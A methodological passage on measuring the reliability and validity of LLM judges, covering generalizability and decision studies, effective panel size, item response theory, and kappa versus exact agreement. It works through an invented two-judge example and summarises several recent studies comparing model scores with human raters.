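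When one persona scores more severely than another, the model may only be following its instructions. *SLMJury* (2026), a benchmark of small models as judges, has a strict persona with the instruction "If uncertain, lower the score" and a lenient one that gives partial credit. Real readers also differ in what they like, which appears as an interaction between reader and text.

Personas seem to reproduce interaction poorly. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 detailed descriptions of real people and had it predict their answers to survey questions. In one of its data sets, the model recovered about a third of the differences between people's general levels of response but only a tenth of their departures from those levels on particular questions. If scoring texts works like answering surveys, a panel of personas would reproduce differences in readers' harshness better than differences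 in their tastes.

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) is closer to the task of judging texts. It had personas decide which stories were similar and took the majority verdict of ten runs for each persona. Krippendorff's alpha among personas of the same model was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.49 for gpt-oss. When the study pooled all 93 combinations of persona and model, alpha fell to 0.42. Personas therefore agreed more within a model than across models. They still disagreed somewhat within each model, so the personas had some effect, especially with gpt-oss.

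*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) found something similar in simulated discussions. With four models in each discussion, the model explained 31.7% of the variation between posts and the persona explained 5.6%. *Stable Personas* (2026) used ratings of how strongly a model expressed the persona it had been told to play. Persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in those ratings and the model for less than 3%. The two results are compatible, because a model can play a strict critic convincingly and still notice the same faults in a story as it does when playing a teacher.

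The number of independent opinions in a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a common estimate is

```
effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

The effective number of judges is the actual number divided by the design effect from survey sampling. It cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however many judges the panel has. The table gives this limit for error correlations from four studies.

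| Source of the votes | Error correlation | Limit on the effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one Qwen3 judge | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Repeated runs of one MiniMax judge | 0.66–0.71 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Different judges from the same model family | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Judges from different model families | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Panel of nine judges | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Panel of ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 4.9 |

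The figures for repeated runs are from Yang and colleagues. The two figures for model families are from *SynthAVE* (2026), which combined models and prompts into 21 judges of product data and estimated that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. It concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an effective size of 2.18 for its panel of nine, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 for its panel of ten.

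The tasks differed, so the table gives only a rough order. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that differences in model family and prompt style did not fully explain the shared errors. Using judges from different families therefore helps in some tasks but does not make the judges independent. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. Han and Kim note that if a voter prefers the worse reply, every competent judge will disagree with that vote. In their data, three judges all disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected from independent errors. Han and Kim could not tell how much of this came from voters' mistakes.

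It makes sense to treat persona and model as separate factors and run every persona on every model. With four models and three personas, the analysis can separate the effect of the persona prompt from the effect of the model. If judges A and B in the invented study were two personas of one model, all the F ratios would be the same, but the F of 21.7 would be evidence that the two prompts differ in severity with the only model tested.

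## Splitting the variance and choosing how many runs and judges to use

The tests so far have found scatter, a difference in severity and an interaction in the scores of judges A and B. They don't show how much each of these contributes to the error in a score, or whether extra money for scoring would be better spent on more runs or more judges.

In generalizability theory, a generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to project the reliability of other designs, including untested ones. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) applied the theory to tests of creative thinking scored by three untrained raters recruited online. When the task was to imagine the consequences of something, such as people no longer needing sleep, differences in how severely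 the raters scored accounted for 57% of the variance, and differences between the people tested accounted for only 11%.

### The components of the invented study

An analysis of variance on all 36 scores gives mean squares of 16.38 for texts, 28.44 for judges, 1.31 for the interaction and 0.306 for the scatter between repeated scores. These are not yet the components, because each of the first three mixes several sources. The stories' averages differ partly because the stories differ, but also because the two judges disagree about some of them and because scores scatter. The expected value of the text mean square is

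```
scatter + 3 × text-by-judge + 6 × text
```

where 3 is the number of scores each judge gave a story and 6 is the number of scores each story received in all. The expected interaction mean square is the same without the last term, so subtracting it leaves six times the text component. The other components come out the same way:

```
text          = (16.38 − 1.31) / 6    = 2.51
judge         = (28.44 − 1.31) / 18   = 1.51
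text-by-judge = (1.31 − 0.306) / 3    = 0.34
run, residual = 0.306                 = 0.31
```

The judge line divides by 18 because each judge gave 18 scores. The last line lumps run effects together with the residual.

| Source | Variance | Share | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.51 | 54% | 1.58 |
| Judge (severity) | 1.51 | 32% | 1.23 |
| Text-by-judge | 0.34 | 7% | 0.58 |
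| Run and residual | 0.31 | 7% | 0.55 |

Severity is by far the largest source of error here.

### Projecting other designs

Suppose that *k* judges each score every story in *m* runs, and the researcher averages all the scores. The dependability coefficient is then

```
dependability = text / (text + (judge + text-by-judge) / k + (run and residual) / (k × m))
              = 2.51 / (2.51 + 1.84 / k + 0.31 / (k × m))
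```

With one judge and one run, the dependability is 2.51 / 4.66, or 0.54. The third column of the table gives the dependability of other designs.

| Judges | Runs each | Dependability | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Running one judge ten times instead of once raises dependability by only 0.03, because extra runs reduce only the scatter term (0.31). Even with unlimited runs, dependability would not exceed 0.58. Five judges with one run each reach 0.85 with half as many scores as the ten runs. Adding a judge reduces every error term, including scatter, because each judge's score has independent scatter. So for a fixed number of scores, the formula always gives higher dependability with more judges and fewer runs each.

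The formula assumes that the extra judges are as good as the first ones, cost the same and make independent errors. Judges often share errors, as the estimates of effective panel size showed, so the gain from extra judges is usually smaller than the formula predicts.

The last column gives the generalizability coefficient, which leaves the judge component out of the error. *Beyond classical metrics*, a 2026 article on physiological measurements, describes generalizability as a relative measure of consistency, and dependability as an absolute one. As with the two kinds of ICC, generalizability is enough for ranking stories that the same judges scored, but a fixed pass mark requires dependability. Hass and colleagues count values above 0.80 as excellent for either coefficient. With a single score from one judge, generalizability is already about 0.80, but dependability takes four judges to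 reach that level.

### Why 0.90 and 0.54 are both correct

Judge A's ICC for a single run was 0.90, but the dependability of a single score is 0.54. The two figures measure different properties of the same kind of score.

The ICC concerns judge A alone. If judge A always scores T3 higher than other judges would, that preference comes back in every run, so it counts as part of the difference between the stories. Judge A's severity is a constant and drops out. Applying this to the components for both judges, the text-by-judge variance moves from the error to the top of the fraction:

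```
(2.51 + 0.34) / (2.51 + 0.34 + 0.31) = 0.90
```

The 0.54 applies when the judge is considered a draw from a wider population of judges. Severity and the text-by-judge interaction then both count as error, because they would differ with another judge. A school that will only ever use judge A can use the 0.90 to describe how repeatable its scores are. A researcher who wants to write "this story is worth a 6" without adding "according to judge A" should use the 0.54.

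Papers do not always make clear which of these they report. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a judge's dependability reached 0.80 with no more than two runs. That figure measures each judge's agreement with itself, so it does not reflect differences in severity between judges, which were the second-largest source of variance in the study.

### Too few judges and negative variances

All of these projections depend on the estimated judge component of 1.51, which comes from a single difference between two judges. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.24 to about 1,600. No variance on a 1-to-10 scale can exceed about 20, so the interval gives no useful upper limit. The dependability of a single score would be 0.74 if the true component were 0.24, and 0.31 if the component were 5.

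Any pair of judges has this problem. Suppose the true component is 1.51 and many researchers each draw two judges at random to estimate it. A quarter of them will get an estimate below about 0.1 and conclude that judges hardly differ, and another quarter will get one above about 2. Adding stories or runs would barely help. Even with 12 judges, the interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly three times it. The projection for five judges is therefore a rough guide to what is worth trying, and a researcher who adds those judges should estimate the components again.

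Subtracting mean squares can also give a negative estimate of a variance, even though a variance itself can't be negative. For example, to separate judge A's run effect from the residual, we subtract the residual mean square of 0.389 from the earlier test's run mean square of 0.056 and divide by six, the number of stories, which gives −0.06. The estimate can fall below zero when the true variance is very small and the run averages happen to differ less than scatter alone would usually make them, as they did here.

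Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as Song and colleagues did. A reported zero then means the effect was too small to distinguish from noise. *CyclicJudge* reports a variance of 0.000 between repeated answers from Gemini and Claude for this reason, but warns that the true variance isn't exactly zero. Replacing negatives with zero also makes estimates slightly too high on average, because it removes errors in only one direction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore keeps the negative values when it calculates error variances and uses zeros only when it reports shares. Restricted maximum likelihood, another way to estimate the components, doesn't produce negative values.

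### Seven AI raters and 30 students

Song and colleagues used this method on writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which American students take for college credit. Thirty students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

The scores here are meant to measure a student's ability, so a difference in quality between two of the student's emails counts as error, even if the raters score both accurately. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the projected generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

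The AI raters did worse mainly because they ordered the students differently. For the picture stories, the variance left after accounting for students, tasks, raters and the interactions between pairs of them was 0.311 for the AI raters and 0.068 for the human ones. The analysis has no separate term for repeated runs, so the 0.311 could come from disagreement between raters, variation between runs of the same rater, or both. The AI panel included GPT-3.5, so a panel of good current models might do much better.

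Song and colleagues also report that the human raters varied more in severity than the models did. But there were only two human raters, so this estimate is as weak as the one for judges A and B.

A coefficient can change a lot when a source of variance is treated as fixed. In the study, the coefficient for a single AI rater scoring one email reply is 0.65 if the claim concerns only that email task and 0.29 if it concerns email tasks in general. For a human rater, the figures are 0.85 and 0.54. An ordinary correlation between two raters on one task corresponds to the higher figure, because a student's luck with that task counts as ability.

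Adding raters did not always improve reliability. One human with two AI raters was more reliable than three AI raters, but for email replies this group was less reliable than one human with one AI rater. Each rater had equal weight in the average, so adding the second AI rater cut the human's share from a half to a third. The simple formula for *k* judges can't predict this, because it assumes that all judges are equally good.

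### Errors in a benchmark's average

Benchmark developers usually want an AI system's average score over many texts. Averaging largely cancels out disagreements about particular texts, but it doesn't remove the judge's severity.

*CyclicJudge* shows this with five models that answered questions and also judged one another's answers. For GPT-5.2's answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, the questions contributed 0.63 to the variance of a single score, differences between repeated answers 0.08, the judges 0.34 and everything else (the residual) 0.56. Averaging over the 80 questions divides every part except the judges' by 80. The questions then contribute 0.008 and the residual 0.007, but a single judge still contributes 0.34, over 95% of the total. The judge's share was above 94% for all five models.

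The paper's remedy is to give each answer to one judge, rotating through the panel so that every judge scores the same number of answers. Each judge's severity then has the same weight in every system's average. The experiment compared this with other ways to use a budget of five scores per question. The last column shows how often the top-ranked system differed from the full panel's choice.

| How the judges were used | Wrong system ranked first |
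|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer per question | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% |

Rotation beats using all five judges on the same answer because it covers five different answers with the same number of judge calls. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health support sessions, a single judge failed to pick the panel's winner in 20% of repetitions, while all the methods that used several judges picked it every time. Because the panel's choice counts as correct, the test would not detect a bias that all five judges share.

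Rotation is a bad idea when the scores of individual texts matter. If judge A scored half of a class's stories and judge B the other half, the class average would be fair, but B's students would lose almost two points each. Rotation also corrects only for a judge's average severity. A judge that is especially harsh on one system still distorts the comparison, though less than if it had judged every text.

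Messing reaches similar conclusions about cost. Three judges decided whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 50,760 requests costing about $12. The shares of variance quoted earlier from this work were for the uncertainty in the benchmark's average. For single verdicts, the largest share, 43.9%, came from the judges' disagreement about particular replies, while prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The disagreement came from a small minority of borderline replies.

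The decision study starts from one prompt, one judge and one run. Using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error of the average by 49% but take nine times as many judge calls. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight runs, would cut it by only another 3% and take 120 times as many calls as the starting design. Messing treats the judges as fixed, so these projections leave out differences in severity between judges. Generalising to other judges would require wider intervals.

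Mixing stronger and weaker models does not seem to explain why the judges disagreed. When Messing used three leading models, the share due to disagreement about particular replies was 60.6%, compared with 23.8% for the original mix in the same check. The small effect of prompt wording is less certain. A language model wrote the alternative prompts, so they may be more alike than prompts written by different researchers, and Messing calls the estimate a lower bound.

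Messing suggests that a pilot with 30 texts, two prompts and three repeats, or about 180 requests, is enough to find the largest component of the variance. Estimating disagreement between judges also requires at least two judges to score part of the sample.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

*Ask Which, Not How Good* uses the variance components to calculate the minimum detectable difference between two systems, in points. It tested 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each, on four sets of questions. Nine judges scored every answer from 0 to 5 in three runs. At first, a software cache returned 99.8% of the repeats unchanged, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

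Both systems answer the same questions and face the same judges, so hard questions and severe judges affect them equally. The errors that remain are those that affect one system more than the other:

```
error variance = system-by-question / questions
               + system-by-judge / judges
               + system-by-question-by-judge / (questions × judges)
               + residual / (questions × judges × runs)

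minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)
```

The system-by-judge term is a judge's tendency to favour one system across all questions, which, as noted earlier, more questions do not reduce. For MT-Bench, the published figures imply a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029, a system-by-question variance of 0.286 and about 0.38 for the last two terms together. These give the following minimum detectable differences for one run:

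| Questions | Judges | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.48 |

Adding a second judge therefore helps about as much here as adding unlimited questions. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across the four sets.

The name is slightly misleading. An observed difference of 0.63 would barely reach significance, but a study would detect a true difference of 0.63 only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.90 for an 80% chance of detection.

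The paper compares these limits with 60 published improvements, converted to the same 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. The 17 improvements on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 points, and all were below the limit for that benchmark.

That comparison is harsh on papers that claim an improvement only according to the judge they used. With the judge fixed, the system-by-judge term drops out, and the limit for 80 questions falls from 0.54 to about 0.25. That is still above the median MT-Bench improvement, so many of the claims look weak even by this standard.

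### How the panel and the prompt change the limit

Because one judge's preferences never average out, reliability also has a ceiling. With one judge and unlimited questions, the generalizability coefficient can't exceed

```
system / (system + system-by-judge)
```

*Ask Which, Not How Good* calculated this ceiling for all nine judges and for the six current models among them. The other three were an older model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate run through a different provider. The table also gives the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 questions and three runs.

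| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, nine-judge panel | Judges needed, six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Questions chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The six-judge figures are more useful because nobody would choose a deliberately weak judge for a real evaluation. The large gap between the two panels also shows that any single reliability figure depends on the pool of possible judges, so a claim that MT-Bench needs five judges, or 25, has no clear meaning until the researcher states which judges could have been on the panel.

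Improving the prompt can be more cost-effective than adding judges. The main study used one general rubric for all four sets. When the judges instead used MT-Bench's prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

Asking judges to choose between two answers raised the ceiling further, to 0.986, although this test had only 11 systems and four judges. The judges hardly differed in which systems they favoured, so one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so such a study has to present every pair in both orders. It also needs many questions, because even with 500 questions and one judge, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was about 10 percentage points.

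For scoring on MT-Bench, the best use of 120 scores per system was 30 questions, four judges and one run. With 1,080 scores, it was 108 questions, ten judges and one run. One run was best at every budget the paper examined, which fits the projections for judges A and B. The pilot still needs repeated runs to separate scatter from disagreement.

### The item response approach

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi and colleagues apply it to judges by treating each text as a student and each version of the judge's prompt as a question. They use four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

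The model gives each text a latent quality θ, a position on a hidden scale that all four prompts share. The probability of a score of *k* or higher is

```
P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − β_k)))
```

Each prompt has its own thresholds β, which work like the cutpoints in ordinal regression, and its own discrimination α, which measures how sharply its scores respond to θ. Suppose the threshold for a score of 4 is 0. With an α of 2, a text with θ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text with θ = −0.5 has a 27% chance. With an α of 1, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the scores separate the two texts less well.

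The "latent quality" θ can reflect a judge's biases as well as the quality of the text. The researchers fit the model to one judge at a time, so θ captures whatever raises or lowers that judge's scores consistently under all four prompts. If the judge gives long texts higher scores under every prompt, long texts get a high θ.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the model. The first is stability across prompts. For each prompt, they group the texts by score, calculate the variance of θ within each group and average these variances. They then divide the standard deviation of the four prompts' averages by their mean, and consider a result below 0.1 acceptable. For example, averages of 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32 give about 0.05.

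This measure can miss instability that shifts all scores equally. If typos in the prompt raised every text's score by one point, the same texts would still be grouped together, so the measure would be 0. Researchers who use it should also compare the average scores under each prompt.

The other measure is marginal reliability:

```
marginal reliability = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + average uncertainty variance of θ)
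```

Choi and colleagues require at least 0.7 and take a lower value as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. None of the seven judges they tested at temperature zero met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries, but not for coherence, where its stability figure was 0.29.

On the text tasks, reliability was lowest for judging whether replies in a conversation were understandable. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53, which fails the 0.7 rule. This is probably because nearly all the replies were understandable, so there was little variation to measure, and because the yes-or-no scale could not record small differences. It is hard to believe that seven fairly capable models cannot judge whether a chat reply makes sense, especially since most of them passed on the naturalness and coherence of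 the same replies.

Another experiment in the paper supports part of this explanation. When the researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one but kept the same model and replies, GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

### Reliability that comes from the texts

Zhu tested how much of a reliability coefficient comes from the judge, using short answers to science questions. Each answer was checked against a list of ten points it might contain. Zhu built the answers from these points, so the correct verdict for each point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave readable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the points.

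The coefficient was KR-20, a measure of internal consistency. It is high when answers that contain one point on the checklist also tend to contain the others:

```
KR-20 = (K / (K − 1)) × (1 − sum of p × (1 − p) / variance of total scores)
```

Here *K* is the number of points on the checklist and *p* is the share of answers that get a yes on a given point. In the correct verdicts, *p* is about 0.55 for each point and the variance of the totals is 4.67. This gives (10/9) × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52.

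Zhu's exact coefficients were 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect scorer would have had almost the same "reliability" as this judge, which made mistakes. The close match is partly luck. Errors spread at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which raised it again.

In the simulation mentioned at the start, Zhu varied the spread in answer quality and the judge's error rate separately. A spread of 0 means all answers were equally likely to contain each point, and a spread of 0.8 means they ranged from very poor to very good.

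| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

A value of about 0.45 could come from a judge with 10% errors or from one with 20% errors and more varied answers.

With only one judge and one prompt, the analysis cannot estimate judge variance. If the judge is too generous to an answer on several points, the analysis counts that generosity as part of the answer's quality.

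Choi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by varying the prompt, as Zhu acknowledges. But their marginal reliability still depends on how much the texts vary in quality, which undermines a fixed threshold of 0.7. For example, Judge A's ICC for a single run is 0.90 with all six stories, but 0.69 without the worst story, T1, and the best, T6. The judge would then fail, even though its scores for the other four stories are the same.

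The threshold makes more sense when the texts are a fair sample of those the judge will score in use. A low value then means the scores won't separate such texts well, whatever the cause.

A dependability coefficient also isn't the chance that a decision is correct. In Zhu's data, with a pass mark of five points, 92.8% of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right, but a version of the coefficient designed for pass marks was 0.60. The same coefficient was only 0.54 for the correct verdicts.

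Zhu's main remedy is to get information about the judge itself, either from correct verdicts or from several wordings of the prompt. With correct verdicts, a researcher can calculate every coefficient twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the correct ones, and treat only the difference as possible evidence about the judge. Reporting the errors directly is even more useful. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist entries accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the researcher would know which entries to rewrite.

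Without correct answers, researchers can instead vary the wording, ideally using more than the three versions in Zhu's simulations. In either case, Zhu asks them to report the spread of the texts alongside any reliability coefficient. For judge A, they would report the ICC (0.90), the standard deviation of the stories' average scores (1.75 points) and the standard deviation of repeated scores for one story (0.58 points). Dropping T1 and T6 reduces the standard deviation of the averages to 0.92 points but doesn't change the standard deviation of repeated scores.

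## Checking the scores against people and other outside evidence

Suppose two judges each give a story one point for every 500 words. Their scores are perfectly repeatable, separate long stories from short ones and agree with each other, but they don't measure quality. Shuffling a story's paragraphs would reveal this, because the scores would stay the same. However, planting a difference like this only reveals faults that somebody thought to test for.

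Researchers also compare the scores with evidence that does not come from an LLM judge. For a maths answer, that can be the known solution. For a story or an essay, it is usually scores given by human readers.

### Correlation, average error and exact agreement

Suppose a panel of teachers reads the six stories in the invented study and agrees on a score for each.

| Text | Teachers | Judge A, average | Judge B, average |
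|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| T2 | 6 | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| T3 | 4 | 5.67 | 2.67 |
| T4 | 6 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| T5 | 6 | 7.33 | 4.67 |
| T6 | 8 | 8.33 | 7.00 |

The usual measures of agreement do not pick the same winner.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the teachers | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 0.83 points | 1.17 points |
| Average difference from the teachers | +0.61 points | −1.17 points |
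| Exact agreement in run 1 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Judge B orders the stories almost exactly as the teachers do, but scores every one of them too low. Correlation is blind to severity, so it favours judge B, while average error and exact agreement favour judge A. Severity is also the easier fault to repair. Adding 1.17 points to judge B's scores cuts its average error to 0.22, while subtracting 0.61 from judge A's only cuts its error to 0.61, because judge A is wrong about particular stories. (Both corrected figures are flattering, since the same six stories supplied the correction and the test.)

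With only six stories, the 95% interval for judge A's correlation runs from 0.28 to 0.99.

### How 88% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.19

Exact agreement is easy to misread when most texts deserve the same verdict. Suppose teachers and a judge each pass or fail 100 stories.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers pass | 86 | 4 |
| Teachers fail | 8 | 2 |

The teachers and the judge agreed on 88% of the stories. But the teachers passed 90% of the stories and the judge passed 94%, so unrelated verdicts would agree on 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06, or 85.2%. Cohen's kappa, the counterpart of Fleiss' kappa for two raters, is therefore only (0.88 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.19.

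If the teachers and the judge had each failed half of the stories, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. A judge that passed every story would agree with the teachers on 90 of these 100 stories, two more than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be zero.

Some researchers think kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are too low for skewed ratings like these. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judges with human raters on legal search results and recommended Gwet's AC2, which assumes much less chance agreement when ratings are skewed. For unweighted pass-or-fail verdicts, Gwet's coefficient is 0.86 for the judge in the table but 0.89 for the judge that passes everything, so it seems a poor test of whether a judge can recognise bad work.

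Pradhan and colleagues also show how much a judge's rank depends on the measure. Llama 2 70B had the lowest exact agreement of the six (26%) and the lowest kappa (0.07), but the second-highest rank correlation (0.68). Like judge B, it put the results in roughly the right order but usually gave them the wrong scores.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is clearer to report sensitivity and specificity. The judge in the table passed 86 of the 90 stories that deserved to pass, a sensitivity of 96%, but failed only 2 of the 10 that deserved to fail, a specificity of 20%. Its low specificity makes it unsuitable for catching weak stories.

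### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of this kind, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Each model chose between two answers at temperature zero.

| Benchmark | What the labels record | Range of kappa | Exact agreement minus kappa, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Experts' preferences | 0.38–0.51 | 38.6 points |
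| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 0.27–0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | A chosen and a rejected answer | 0.62–0.90 | 10.2 points |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below exact agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, had 84.9% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between 84.9% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.51, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, because the possible verdicts are the first answer, the second answer or a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be 69% for kappa to fall to 0.51. A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that exact agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Picking a winner in those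 comparisons would then lower a judge's kappa but not its exact agreement. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but both figures should cover the same comparisons.

A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. It agreed with people's preferences about as well as the other judges did, but was much worse at telling which answer was correct. A judge's agreement with people on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

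### Stable judges with a position bias

Norman and colleagues also ran 16 of the judges repeatedly and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. Each answer appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Position bias is the difference between one half and the share of the time a judge chooses a given position.

Two judges had a test–retest reliability (agreement with themselves across runs) above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, so it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. We should expect this combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, whenever repeated runs keep the answers in the same order. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect reliability and the largest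 possible bias, 0.5.

Length bias, by contrast, was tiny. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges. Length bias may therefore be a smaller problem than it was for older models, although this result comes from a single prompt.

From these findings they derive a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to exact agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
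2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at temperature zero, with response caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This is a sensible minimum for judges that compare two answers. The limit in the last step is lenient, since a judge could favour one position almost 60% of the time and pass. The protocol needs additions for a judge that scores one text at a time, because severity matters for such a judge and none of the five steps measures it. Position in a pair does not matter in that case. Repeat runs at temperature zero are suitable only if people will use the judge at that setting.

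### Repeatable scores that people do not share

The Japanese study of simulated counselling, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, used repeated runs and a human panel. Fifteen experts and four LLM evaluators rated 18 sessions from 1 to 5 on overall quality and four counselling skills, and each session had 8 to 10 expert ratings. The ICC for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the evaluator and the skill.

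High ICCs did not ensure agreement with the experts. All four evaluators had ICCs of at least 0.90 for partnership, which covers how collaboratively the counsellor works with the client. Claude Opus 4.8's partnership scores averaged 0.02 points below the expert panel's, but GPT-5.5's were about three quarters of a point above. All four evaluators rated overall quality too high, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale.

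Severity was not the only problem. Twelve of the sessions used GPT-4-turbo as the counsellor, six with a minimal prompt and six with a structured one. These are the average scores for overall quality:

| Rater | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

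The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored the minimal ones higher. With only six sessions of each kind, the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, anyone who had used either model to choose a prompt would have chosen the one the experts thought worse, and subtracting a constant from the model's scores would not have changed that choice. The models' written reasons suggest why their scores differed from the experts' judgements. The models often rewarded a respectful tone, clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised hasty advice and shallow reflection of the client's feelings.

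*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a wider gap with two small models that run locally. Nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored the same answers three times.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
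| Average difference from people | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. The two judges also correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people, so a researcher who checked one against the other would have been falsely reassured. Both judges are weak by current standards, and all the answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's best judges.

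The averages also hide differences between tasks. Llama's correlation with people was 0.59 for factual questions and 0.03 for mathematics.

### People as an imperfect standard

When a judge disagrees with people, the people might be wrong. In the counselling study, the reliability of a single expert's ratings (ICC) was only 0.20 to 0.26 for overall quality and three of the four skills. It was 0.03 for the fourth, "softening sustain talk", which means handling a client's arguments against change. The simulated clients rarely resisted change, so the experts had little to rate. A judge's disagreement with one expert about that skill is therefore almost no evidence that the judge is wrong.

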